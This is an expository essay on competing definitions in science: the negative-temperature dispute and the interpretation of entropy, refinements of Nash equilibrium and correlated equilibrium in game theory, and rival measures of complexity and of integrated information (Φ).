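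Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued that only the last column gives a consistent theory, first in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (Dunkel and Hilbert, 2013) and then in *Nature Physics* in 2014. They require the pressure derived from the entropy to equal the mechanical pressure. In one of their examples, a single quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length *L* has energy proportional to *n*²/*L*², for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …. Its energy *E* falls as the box gets longer, so it pushes outwards on the end with a force of 2*E*/*L*. The number of states up to energy *E* is proportional to *L*√*E*, and the entropy based on it gives exactly this force. The number of states near *E* is proportional to *L*/√*E*, and the entropy based on it gives a negative temperature and a force of −2*E*/*L*, as if the particle pulled the ends together.

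Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, replied that bodies in thermal equilibrium must have the same temperature, and that the Gibbs definition violates this. If 75 of 100 spins have energy ε, their Boltzmann temperature is about −0.9 ε/*k* and their Gibbs temperature is about 5 million ε/*k*. An ordinary gas can also have a temperature of 5 million ε/*k*, so by the Gibbs definition the two should be in equilibrium. But if one spin passes its energy to the gas, the number of arrangements of the spins nearly triples, and the number of states of the gas rises slightly. Energy will therefore flow from the spins to the gas. Boltzmann's definition predicts this, because a body with a negative temperature is hotter than any body with a positive one.

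Frenkel and Warren set aside examples such as the particle in a box, because Gibbs himself had warned against expecting thermodynamics to work for very small systems. They also proved that Boltzmann's entropy meets Dunkel and Hilbert's own requirement for large systems. Physicists who had produced negative temperatures in ultracold atoms also replied, in *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"* (2014). They applied the quantum version of Gibbs's best-known formula, −*k* ∫ ρ ln ρ, to a system whose energy can fluctuate. They found that this entropy satisfies all of Dunkel and Hilbert's conditions and allows negative temperatures, which supports Boltzmann's side in this dispute.

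For large systems, Frenkel and Warren seem to have the better argument, because a temperature that doesn't indicate which way heat will flow is of little use in thermodynamics. For a single isolated particle, there may be no definition that meets every requirement.

The dispute over negative temperatures continues. A body with a negative temperature gains entropy when it gives up heat, so an engine could turn heat from a single such body entirely into work. Frenkel and Warren point out that this isn't perpetual motion, because someone has to spend energy preparing the body first. Bauer (2026), in *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath*, notes that Struchtrup avoids the problem by denying that negative temperatures are real. Bauer accepts them and assigns a temperature to the engine as well. To do this, he imagines many copies of the engine exchanging energy and finds their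 most probable distribution by maximizing Shannon's formula. Work extraction then amounts to heat flowing from a hotter body to a cooler engine.

### Knowledge or physics

From 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that Gibbs's entropy is Shannon's measure applied to what we don't know about a system's microstate. On this view, ρ describes our knowledge rather than the gas itself, and we should choose the ρ with the highest entropy that fits what we have measured, because any other choice would assume something we have no evidence for. If we know only that a die's average score is 4.5, for instance, this rule makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it, from 5 per cent for a 1 to 35 per cent for a 6. If we know only the average energy of a gas, the same rule makes the probability of a microstate fall exponentially with its energy, which is the distribution physicists already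 used.

In *Entropy*, James Binney (2026) also treats entropy as one concept when he recounts its history. He dates a clear understanding of it to 1947 and credits the final step to a mathematician at Bell Labs.

Goldstein and colleagues think Jaynes was wrong about what entropy is. Suppose a sealed room contains a battery-powered heater, and we don't know whether it is on. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is *S*₁ if the heater is off and a higher value, *S*₃, if it is on. If we give each possibility a probability of one half, Gibbs's formula yields (*S*₁ + *S*₃)/2 + *k* ln 2, which is wrong in both cases. They also point out that heat flows from hot to cold in distant stars, where nobody has beliefs about it. For them, Boltzmann's entropy is a property of the actual gas because the gas has a definite microstate whether or not anyone knows it, while it does not have a ρ, the probability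 distribution in Gibbs's formula, in the same sense.

A follower of Jaynes could reply that entropy measures what we don't know about the microstate once we know the macrostate, and that the macrostate includes whether the heater is on. This answers the example, but ρ is then uniform over the microstates that look like the actual one, so Gibbs's formula reduces to *k* ln *W*. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that bringing in the observer's knowledge is then unnecessary.

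Boltzmann's entropy also depends partly on the observer, because someone has to decide which microstates to treat as the same. Suppose each half of the box contains *N* molecules, and we remove the wall. If the gases are different, they mix and the entropy rises by 2*Nk* ln 2. If they are the same, nothing noticeable happens and the entropy doesn't rise. Suppose instead that the gases differ in a way nobody can yet detect. A chemist who treats them as the same will calculate no increase, and will make no false predictions until someone finds a way to separate them. Jaynes used cases like this to argue that entropy depends on which properties we choose to control. Goldstein and colleagues accept that there is a human element in the choice of macrostates, but reply that once we have made the choice, whether the entropy rises is an objective question, and that the exact choice matters less as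 systems get larger.

The formula doesn't determine what to count. To get the right answer when the gases are the same, we must count microstates that differ only in which molecule is where as one. Gibbs did this by dividing the number of microstates by *N*!, the number of ways to order *N* molecules. *Canonical Thermodynamics* (2025) describes this correction as still under debate, and concludes from the problem that thermodynamic entropy can't be the Shannon-Gibbs entropy of the microstates. A defender of Jaynes would say the problem shows only that we had been counting the wrong things.

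### Why the formula keeps turning up

Frigg and Werndl are pluralists about entropy. They find that nearly all the entropies they examine are mathematically variants of some measure of information, but warn that these have different meanings and play different roles. The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, for example, measures how unpredictable a chaotic system is, whether or not the system involves heat. If we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole part, each step brings a new binary digit to the front, so the entropy is one bit per step. For almost every starting number, the algorithmic complexity of the digits grows at the same rate.

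Frigg and Werndl also use a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse. Two things are formally analogous if the same mathematics describes them, and materially analogous if the things themselves also share properties. Frigg and Werndl call the analogy between two entropies of chaotic systems merely formal. The two definitions have the same structure, but only one involves probabilities.

The formula appears in both physics and communication because they involve the same counting problem. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose which 75 of 100 spins have energy ε, and exactly as many 100-letter messages with 75 As and 25 Bs. As the length grows with the proportions fixed, the logarithm of the count divided by the length approaches Shannon's *H*. The shared counting problem explains why theorems carry over from one subject to the other, but we still need to know what the arrangements are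 and what depends on them. A well-shuffled deck of cards has an entropy of about 226 bits, but this doesn't give the deck a temperature, because the order of the cards has no effect on their energy.

In some cases the connection is physical. In 1929 Leo Szilard imagined a gas of one molecule in a box at temperature *T*. If we know which half the molecule is in, we can slide a piston into the empty half and let the molecule push it back, which turns *kT* ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a record of one bit releases at least the same amount of heat, so the engine yields no net work once the record is erased. This is a better reason to connect Shannon's entropy with Clausius's than the resemblance between their formulas. But it applies only to information about something that can do work, and not, for example, to the one bit we learn from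 hearing how a coin landed in another city.

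## Equilibrium in game theory: competing refinements and correlated equilibrium

Game theorists have many definitions for what seems to be one idea: how rational people act when each person's result depends on what the others do. John Nash gave the standard definition in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random.

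Some Nash equilibria are implausible. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) gives an example, retold here with shops. A newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop in a town that already has one. If she stays out, she makes 2 elsewhere and the existing owner makes 5. If she opens, he can share the market, which gives her 4 and him 1, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

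In one equilibrium she opens and he shares. In another he plans a price war and she stays out. She can't gain by opening, since she would get 0 instead of 2, and his plan doesn't affect his payoff as long as she stays out. But if she did open, the price war would lower his payoff by 1, so he would have no reason to carry out his threat.

### Ruling out empty threats

In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that we can treat as a separate game. The owner's decision after the newcomer opens is one such part. A price war is not his best choice there, so subgame perfection rules out the second equilibrium.

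Suppose instead that she can open a large shop or a small one, and he has to respond before he knows which. His decision no longer starts a separate game, because the outcome also depends on something he hasn't seen, so subgame perfection no longer rules out his threat. David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) does rule it out. It gives each player beliefs about what has happened so far and requires them to do what is best given those beliefs, even at points that the equilibrium never reaches. If sharing earns the owner 1 and a price war earns him 0 whatever the size of her shop, he should share whatever he believes.

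Selten's own improvement, in 1975, was to assume that players make mistakes. Every player takes every possible action with at least a tiny probability, and a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of the resulting equilibria as those minimum probabilities shrink to zero. If the newcomer opens by mistake once in a thousand times, planning a price war lowers the owner's average payoff by 0.001, which is enough to rule out the plan.

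Roger Myerson added in 1978 that costly mistakes should be much rarer than cheap ones, and called the result proper equilibrium. The difference matters in the following game, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Bottom and Right form a perfect equilibrium, because the column player may think the row player is more likely to play Middle by mistake than Top. But against Right, Middle gives the row player 2 less than Bottom does, while Top gives only 1 less. Under Myerson's rule, the worse mistake is far less likely, so the column player should expect Top far more often than Middle and switch to Left. The row player should then choose Top.

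### Demands that conflict

In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) began with requirements that a solution should satisfy instead of another definition. One was backward induction, the idea behind subgame perfection. Another was iterated dominance, which means the solution should survive if we delete a dominated strategy (one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse) and then delete any that have become dominated. A third was invariance, which means the solution shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of how we describe the game.

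Sequential equilibrium violates invariance. Suppose a player can take a sure 3, or choose M, which pays 2 or 4 depending on the opponent's response, or B, which pays 1 or 2. M is better than B whatever the opponent does. If we describe this as one choice among three, there is a sequential equilibrium in which the player takes the 3, because the opponent would assume any other move was B and respond in the way that makes M pay only 2. If we instead describe the player as first deciding whether to take the 3 and then choosing between M and B, that equilibrium disappears, because the opponent now has to expect M, and the opponent's best response to M pays the player 4.

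Hillas and Kohlberg use two of Kohlberg and Mertens's examples to show that no definition that picks a single equilibrium can meet all the demands. In the first, the row player should clearly choose Top:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The column player gets 2 either way. Middle and Bottom are both dominated, so we can delete either first. If we delete Bottom first, Right becomes dominated and the solution is Top and Left. If we delete Middle first, Left becomes dominated and the solution is Top and Right.

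In the second example, Ann can take 1 from Bob or play a guessing game with him. Bob picks left or right, and Ann wins 2 from him if she guesses correctly and loses 2 to him if she doesn't. By backward induction, Bob should pick each side half the time, which makes the guessing game worth nothing to Ann, so she takes the 1. Suppose that, after turning down the 1, she can also enter a lottery that gives her the 1 with probability α and otherwise commits her to guessing left. This adds nothing new, because she could already have drawn lots at the start between taking the 1 and guessing left. Invariance therefore requires the same solution. But backward induction now requires Bob to pick left with probability (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α), which is 5/12 when α is 1/2, to keep the lottery from becoming too attractive.

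Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that a solution should be a set of equilibria. They called a set stable if every game with small enough mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller set has this property. In the first example, the stable set contains both Top-Left and Top-Right, so it leaves the column player's choice open.

This definition didn't meet all their demands either. Faruk Gul found a game with a stable set that doesn't include the only subgame-perfect outcome. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, offered a new definition that was supposed to meet every demand, but Hillas and Kohlberg later acknowledged a problem with invariance and an error in one of the proofs. They credit Mertens with a family of definitions, based on topology, that meets them all. Since Mertens was working from the list of demands, his success shows that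 the demands are consistent once solutions can be sets, but it is little evidence that they are the right ones.

Some theorists reject backward induction itself because it requires players to keep assuming that someone is rational even after that person makes a move no rational player would make. Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine showed in 1988 that if a surprising move can mean that the payoffs are not as described, every Nash equilibrium can be sustained, including the one with the threat of a price war.

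### A partial reunion

Two of the refinements, perfect and sequential equilibrium, turned out to be closer than they looked. Blume and Zame (1994), in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, fixed the order of moves and what each player knows, and let the payoffs at each possible end of the game vary freely. They proved that for almost all payoffs, the two kinds of equilibrium use exactly the same strategies. The exceptional payoffs form a set of lower dimension than the set of all possible payoffs, like a line in a plane.

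Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and Kreps and Wilson had already shown that the converse nearly holds. Blume and Zame describe both kinds as limits of equilibria in games where players make small mistakes, except that for sequential equilibrium the payoffs may also differ slightly from those of the original game. The definitions can therefore disagree only where a tiny change in payoffs abruptly changes the set of equilibria. Both definitions can be written as finite lists of polynomial inequalities, and sets defined this way can change abruptly only at exceptional payoffs.

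The two definitions have different motivations, but both depend on what happens as mistakes become rare, which makes the agreement in the theorem less surprising. Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* extended the agreement to quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other players' future mistakes but not their own.

Some of the exceptions are realistic. In an example of Mertens's, two people agree on the right decision and vote on who should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks one of them. Someone who is at least as likely as the other to make a mistake does better to let the other decide, so in every perfect equilibrium at least one person votes for the other. But someone who worries only about the other's mistakes should vote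 for themselves, and in the only equilibrium without dominated strategies, both do. This game is exceptional because many of its endings have the same payoffs, which happens naturally whenever different routes lead to the same result.

### A private signal in Chicken

Robert Aumann took a different direction in 1974 and made the definition wider. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

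| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3. The expected payoff is then 14/3 both for swerving (6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) and for going straight (7 × 2/3).

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only what to do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving gives 4 on average and going straight gives 3.5, so this driver also obeys. Each driver gets 5 on average, which is more than 14/3 and more than both could get by tossing a coin to choose among the Nash equilibria.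 The signals have to be private, because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that a player who learns only their own action can't gain by choosing a different one, provided the others play theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

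### Three roads to one definition

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, arrived at the definition without a mediator. He assumed that players always choose what is best given what they know, which may include facts unrelated to the game. He also assumed a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. He proved that their choices then form a correlated equilibrium, and that every correlated equilibrium can arise this way.

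The proof is short. Swerving was the driver's best choice in every situation in which the driver swerved, so it is also best on average over all those situations. A driver who heard only the word "swerve" from a mediator would calculate that same average.

Learning is the second route to correlated equilibrium. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described a simple rule for playing the same game many times. After swerving, a driver works out how much more they would have earned by going straight in every round in which they swerved. The more they would have gained, the more likely they are to switch next time. If everybody follows this rule, the frequencies of the outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had proved a similar result in 1997 for players who make calibrated forecasts of one another's actions and choose the best response. Forecasts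 are calibrated when, for example, actions given a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time.

Suppose 300 rounds of Chicken divide equally among the three outcomes without a crash. One driver swerved in 200 of them and earned 800 in those rounds, but would have earned only 700 by going straight. This is the mediator's condition with frequencies in place of probabilities. Having no regret of this kind is therefore nearly the same as being in a correlated equilibrium, so the important discovery was that such a simple rule eliminates the regret. Learning also doesn't require Aumann's common prior, because the players share a record of what happened.

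The third road is computation. Let *p* be the probability that both drivers swerve, *q* that only the first does, *r* that only the second does, and *s* that they crash. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are

2*q* ≥ *p*, *r* ≥ 2*s*, 2*r* ≥ *p* and *q* ≥ 2*s*

In larger games the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are still linear, so a computer can find one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy *ps* = *qr*, which makes the drivers' choices independent but is not linear, because it multiplies unknowns together. By 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, followed by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, had proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, even with two players. Theorists have generally doubted that polynomial-time methods exist for that class, though they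 were once similarly confident about shortest paths.

If a computer can't find an equilibrium, a market probably can't either. That is a reason to prefer correlated equilibrium as a prediction, but it doesn't show that rational people would play one. The three arguments for correlated equilibrium are also less independent than they seem, since they all rely on the same inequalities.

### A weaker regret and a disputed prior

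The learning result depends on which kind of regret the players try to avoid. A weaker kind compares a player's earnings only with what they would have earned by choosing the same option in every round. Using the weaker kind makes no difference in Chicken, because each driver has only two options, but it can make a difference when players have three.

Suppose two friends each gain 10 by meeting, and they meet half the time at a café and half the time in a park. One of them always takes a taxi to the café, which costs 1, although walking there is free and just as good. This friend earns 9.5 on average. Always walking to the café or always going to the park would each have earned 5, so the friend has no regret of the weaker kind. But the friend would have gained 1 by walking whenever they took the taxi, so this isn't a correlated equilibrium. Avoiding only the weaker regret leads to a larger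 set, the coarse correlated equilibria, which can include strategies that are always worse than another, such as taking the taxi. It is reasonable to try to avoid either kind of regret, but only avoiding the stronger kind leads to Aumann's definition.

Aumann's argument depends on the common prior assumption. He defended it by saying that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Bayesian rationality means maximizing one's expected payoff given one's own probabilities. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that this makes correlated equilibrium unavoidable.

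Aumann himself showed how much depends on it. In the following game, the column player pays the row player the amount shown, or receives it if the number is negative:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left. Without one, the row player may choose between Middle and Bottom, believing the choice has a 2/3 chance of winning 9, while the column player chooses between Centre and Right with the same belief. Each expects to win 3 from the other, and neither expects to gain by switching. Aumann found that the theory places very few restrictions on what can happen without a common prior.

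### What players know about one another

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what players might do if they know only the game and that everyone is rational, know that everyone knows this, and so on. We first remove every strategy that no belief about the other players' choices would make best. We then repeat this, considering only beliefs about strategies not yet removed, until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining strategies are called rationalizable. In Chicken every strategy is rationalizable, so both drivers can go straight, each expecting the other to swerve.

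With three or more players, one also has to decide whether a player may believe that two opponents' choices are correlated. Aumann allowed such beliefs, because the opponents might have attended the same business school. Bernheim objected that a school isn't part of the game. Hillas and Kohlberg side with Aumann. For a player who is unsure how people in general play a game, one opponent's choice is evidence of what another will do. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that if such beliefs are allowed, rationalizability is equivalent to a refined version of correlated equilibrium without the common prior.

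Nash equilibrium requires much more knowledge. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved in 1995 that if two players know the game, know that both are rational, and know what each expects the other to do, those expectations form a Nash equilibrium. With more players, each player's beliefs about different opponents must also be independent, and any two players must hold the same beliefs about a third. The mediator's signals in Chicken don't meet these conditions, because a driver told to swerve doesn't know what the other driver believes. The other driver is certain that the first will swerve if told to go straight, but thinks the chances are even if told to swerve.

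The definitions therefore give different answers about how often two rational drivers can crash:

| Definition | What the drivers know or share | How often they can crash |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizability | The game and everyone's rationality | Every time |
| Correlated equilibrium | Also a common prior | At most 1 time in 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | The game, everyone's rationality and each other's beliefs | Never, or 1 time in 9 |

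The drivers are equally rational in every row. The informal idea of rational play doesn't include how much people know about one another's beliefs, so we can't use it to decide which row is right.

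## Measures of complexity and integrated information that disagree

Many measures of complexity aren't related the way the definitions of equilibrium are, where every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In 2001 the physicist Seth Lloyd listed about forty measures, grouped by whether they measure how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, or how organized it is. The lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010) quote Rolf Landauer as calling most such measures "conspicuously vacuous."

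### Four measures and three strings

If complexity is the length of the shortest program, a million coin tosses are more complex than a novel of the same length. Many people found this unsatisfactory and proposed alternatives. Charles Bennett's logical depth, as Wolfram Science describes it, is the number of steps it takes to reproduce something from its shortest description. Effective complexity, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd favour, is the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. James Crutchfield and Karl Young's statistical complexity is the amount of memory needed to predict a process as well as its past allows.

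We can try these measures on three strings of a million digits. The first is all zeros, and the second comes from coin tosses. The third comes from the middle cell of Rule 30, a cellular automaton as simple as Rule 110. This cell switches between 0 and 1 in a way that looks random. We run Rule 30 for 10¹⁵ steps, record the cell's next million values, and assume that there is no faster way to compute them than running every step.

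| Measure | Zeros | Coin tosses | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | Very short | About a million bits | Very short |
| Logical depth | About a million steps | About a million steps | Over 10¹⁵ steps |
| Effective complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Statistical complexity | 0 | 0 | About 0 |

The coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program contains the whole list and only has to print it. Their effective complexity is low because they have hardly any regularities to describe. A short program generates every Rule 30 digit, so a description of the regularities needn't be longer than that program. The last row is about prediction from observed patterns. Past coin tosses don't help us predict the next one, so we need no memory, and someone who only counts patterns in the Rule 30 digits will treat those digits the same way.

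Statistical complexity and effective complexity, the two measures in the bottom rows, disagree on other strings. A string that repeats a random block of 1,024 digits has a statistical complexity of 10 bits, because we need 10 bits of memory to keep our place in the block. Its effective complexity is low, because apart from the repetition it is random. A long English text has a high effective complexity, because its regularities include the vocabulary and grammar of English.

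Nihat Ay and colleagues proved in 2008 that a string with a high enough effective complexity must also be very deep. The converse is false, because the Rule 30 digits are very deep but don't have high effective complexity. According to Wolfram Science, quite a few of the simpler measures from the 1980s replace the term *p* log *p* in the entropy formula with something that vanishes for both order and disorder. Those measures all count zeros and coin tosses as simple, but their inventors built that in, so the agreement is no evidence that the concept is right.

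In 2013 James Ladyman, James Lambert and Karoline Wiesner argued that some features people associate with complex systems are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. They sorted the measures into types and thought that statistical complexity best captured the order such systems produce. *Measuring complexity* (2019) treats complexity as several different things, including nonlinearity, self-organization, diversity and adaptive behaviour, and examines which of them each measure captures. Gell-Mann and Lloyd also thought capturing all our notions of complexity would take a great many quantities, although they considered their own measure the closest to the ordinary meaning.

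On this view, the rows of the table don't contradict one another, just as a person's height doesn't contradict their weight. That seems right to me for most of these measures, but if they measure different things, none of them can gain support from the others.

### What Φ is meant to measure

In a comment under his 2014 blog post *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew the comparison with computability and called convergence "excellent evidence for the robustness of a concept." He admitted that measures of complexity don't have it, although he and his co-authors had found links between four of them. He also counted the lack of convergence against Φ (phi), the central quantity in integrated information theory.

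The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004 as an account of consciousness. Its quantity Φ is supposed to measure how much consciousness a system has by how much information the whole system carries beyond what its parts carry separately. If two switches copy each other at every step, we can work out both earlier settings from their current ones, which gives us 2 bits. If we cut the connection, we can't work out either switch's earlier setting from its own current one, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch copied itself instead, the parts would carry all the information separately and Φ would be 0. For a larger system, we compare different cuts and use the one that makes the least difference.

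The definition of integrated information has changed several times. The first version measures how much one part of a system varies when the state of the other part is randomized, and vice versa. Version 2.0, from 2008, uses the information that the current state gives about the previous one, assuming that all previous states were equally likely. Version 3.0, from 2014, uses information about both past and future states. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that version 3.0 also distinguishes a small φ for each mechanism in a system from a large Φ for the whole system, while earlier versions had only one quantity.

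Version 2.0 gave some odd results, which *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure* (2014) collects. In one example, the first of two units turns on if either unit was on, and the second copies the first unit's earlier state. If the first is now on and the second is off, then the first must have been off and the second on. If we infer each unit's earlier state only from its own current state, that combination has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The measure is therefore log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, although two on-off units can hold only 2 bits.

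Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, presented the current version. It starts from a new measure of information,

*p* log₂(*p* / *p*₀)

where *p* is the probability that the current state leads to a particular next state, and *p*₀ is the average of that probability over all possible current states. For the two switches that copy each other, *p* is 1 and *p*₀ is 1/4, which gives 2 bits. If each switch copies correctly only 90 per cent of the time, *p* is 0.81 and the result is about 1.4 bits. *System Integrated Information* (2022) applies the new method to small networks and finds, for example, that four units whose state has a single possible cause and a single possible effect score 4 bits in each direction.

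Cutting the system then gives a quantity called φₛ, which determines which set of units is conscious. That set must have a higher φₛ than every other set that overlaps it. Φ is now a separate quantity, the sum of the integrated information of all the causes, effects and overlaps among subsets of those units.

### Hundreds of candidates

In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) showed how easy it is to generate alternative measures. He combined five ways to approximate a system by two disconnected parts, twelve choices of which probabilities to compare, and seven ways to measure the difference between them, which gave 420 combinations. Only a handful had a few attractive properties, such as never being negative and being practical to calculate, and some of those were identical.

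The choices can determine whether a system counts as integrated. In Tegmark's example, the light-sensitive cells in the eye affect the rest of the brain, but the brain does not affect them. A measure that compares predictions for the whole system is positive, because cutting the connection makes those predictions worse, while one that compares predictions only for the eye cells is zero. Tononi's theory requires the measure to be zero here, on the grounds that a conscious system must both affect itself and be affected by itself. Someone who only wanted to measure how connected two things are would have no reason to require this.

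*Computing Integrated Information* (2016) points out that Tegmark's Φ is closer to the small φ of integrated information theory 3.0 than to its large Φ. So even the measures on his shortlist are alternatives to small φ, which is one part of the theory.

### Six measures on the same networks

*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compares six measures in simulations. Five descend from version 2.0 of integrated information theory, and the sixth, causal density, has a separate origin. All six use the states a system actually goes through, rather than assuming that every earlier state was equally likely.

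Two of the measures come from formulas that are equivalent under that assumption. One is the information lost when the system is cut into parts, and the other is the uncertainty gained. Without the assumption, the second exceeds the first by the information the parts share at a single moment. The two definitions of a prime number likewise agree in one setting but differ in a wider one.

The first test used two nodes. Each node's next value was 0.4 times its own current value plus 0.4 times the other's, plus random noise. Mediano and colleagues varied the correlation between the two nodes' noise. They then built six networks of eight nodes: a fully connected network, two networks that earlier researchers had optimized for high whole-minus-sum information, a ring with links in both directions, the same ring with two long-range links added, and a ring with links in only one direction. Finally,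 they generated many random networks.

| Measure | What it measures | Two nodes, as noise becomes more correlated | Highest of the six networks | Random networks, as nodes become more correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Information lost by cutting | Falls below zero | One-way ring | Mostly falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by cutting | Rises without limit | Optimized, weighted | Mostly rises |
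| Integrated synergy | Information the parts give only jointly | Falls to zero | One-way ring | Peaks in the middle |
| Decoder-based | Accuracy lost in reconstructing the past | Falls to zero | One-way ring | Peaks in the middle |
| Geometric | Distance from a system with its links cut | Stays the same | One-way ring | Peaks in the middle |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs | Falls to zero | Optimized, weighted | Peaks in the middle |

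The whole-minus-sum measure can be negative because two strongly correlated nodes carry much of the same information, and adding up the parts counts it twice. Stochastic interaction includes the information the nodes share at the same moment, so a common source of noise raises its value even if the links between the nodes stay the same.

The measures came closest to agreeing on the six networks. All of them ranked the fully connected network last, and each ranked the one-way ring first or second. But the geometric measure and integrated synergy ranked the networks in the same order as a much simpler quantity, the information that the whole system's current state gives about its next one. That quantity takes no account of parts, so the agreement may have little to do with integration. A standard index of wiring complexity ranked the one-way ring last. The result also depended on the strength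 of the links. When Mediano and colleagues weakened them, the two optimized networks had the highest whole-minus-sum scores.

No two measures agreed consistently across all the tests. The decoder-based measure fell as the noise in two nodes became more correlated, but tended to rise with noise correlation in random networks. Mediano and colleagues wanted a measure that is high when parts are connected but still behave differently from one another, and concluded that integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density came closest. They cut every network into equal halves to keep the comparison fair. The original definitions also differ in how to choose the cut, so the measures could disagree further.

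### When Φ has no value

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, found three problems with version 3.0 of the official Φ. The first is that it requires a distance between states, and for units with more than two settings there are several equally natural ways to define that distance. For example, the state (3, 4) is further from (0, 0) than (0, 6) is if we add up the differences (7 against 6), but nearer if we measure in a straight line (5 against 6).

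The second problem is the assumption that all earlier states were equally likely. This makes no sense for a quantity such as a voltage unless it has definite limits. The third is that the next state must depend only on the current one. Suppose a counter goes up or down by 1 at random, and we record only whether it is above 100. The chance that it will still be above 100 at the next step depends on whether it is now at 101 or 5,000, which we haven't recorded. The theory requires trying every way of describing a system and using the one with the highest value, so one such description leaves Φ undefined.

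Version 4.0's information formula uses only probabilities, so it doesn't need a distance between states. The other two problems remain.

### A conscious grid

Aaronson's more basic objection was that Φ can be enormous for systems that hardly anyone would call conscious. His main example, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, is a system that treats a list of *n* numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at *n* points, much as the error-correcting codes on DVDs do. Every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs as much as possible.

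Aaronson used an early definition of Φ, which divides the information crossing each cut by the size of the smaller part and chooses the cut with the lowest ratio. Φ is then the information crossing that cut, without the division. In this example every cut has the same ratio, but the amounts of information differ widely, so Φ is undefined. To get a definite answer, Aaronson made the system *less* integrated by calculating only half the values and outputting each one twice. Φ then equaled half of all the information in the system. For a system of 10¹⁴ numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

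Tononi accepted the conclusion and offered an even simpler case, a square grid of XOR gates, each of which only combines a few bits from its neighbours. Cutting a grid of a million gates in half severs about a thousand links, so its Φ is about 1,000. Aaronson estimated that Φ grows as the square root of the number of gates in such a grid. A single row of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, because severing one link cuts it in two.

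Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He also argued that seeing a blank wall is a richer experience than it seems, because we are aware of countless locations and how they relate to one another. A grid, he said, has the right structure to produce such an experience. Aaronson replied that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, yet under the theory the row of gates is not conscious.

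He also compared Φ to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. We would throw the thermometer away, because clear cases like these are how we know what "hotter" means. In this argument the grid is a counterexample, like Ackermann's function, which anyone could see was calculable although it was not primitive recursive. But we can check that Ackermann's function is calculable by calculating it, whereas Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, acknowledged that there is no independent consciousness-meter for checking a theory's predictions.

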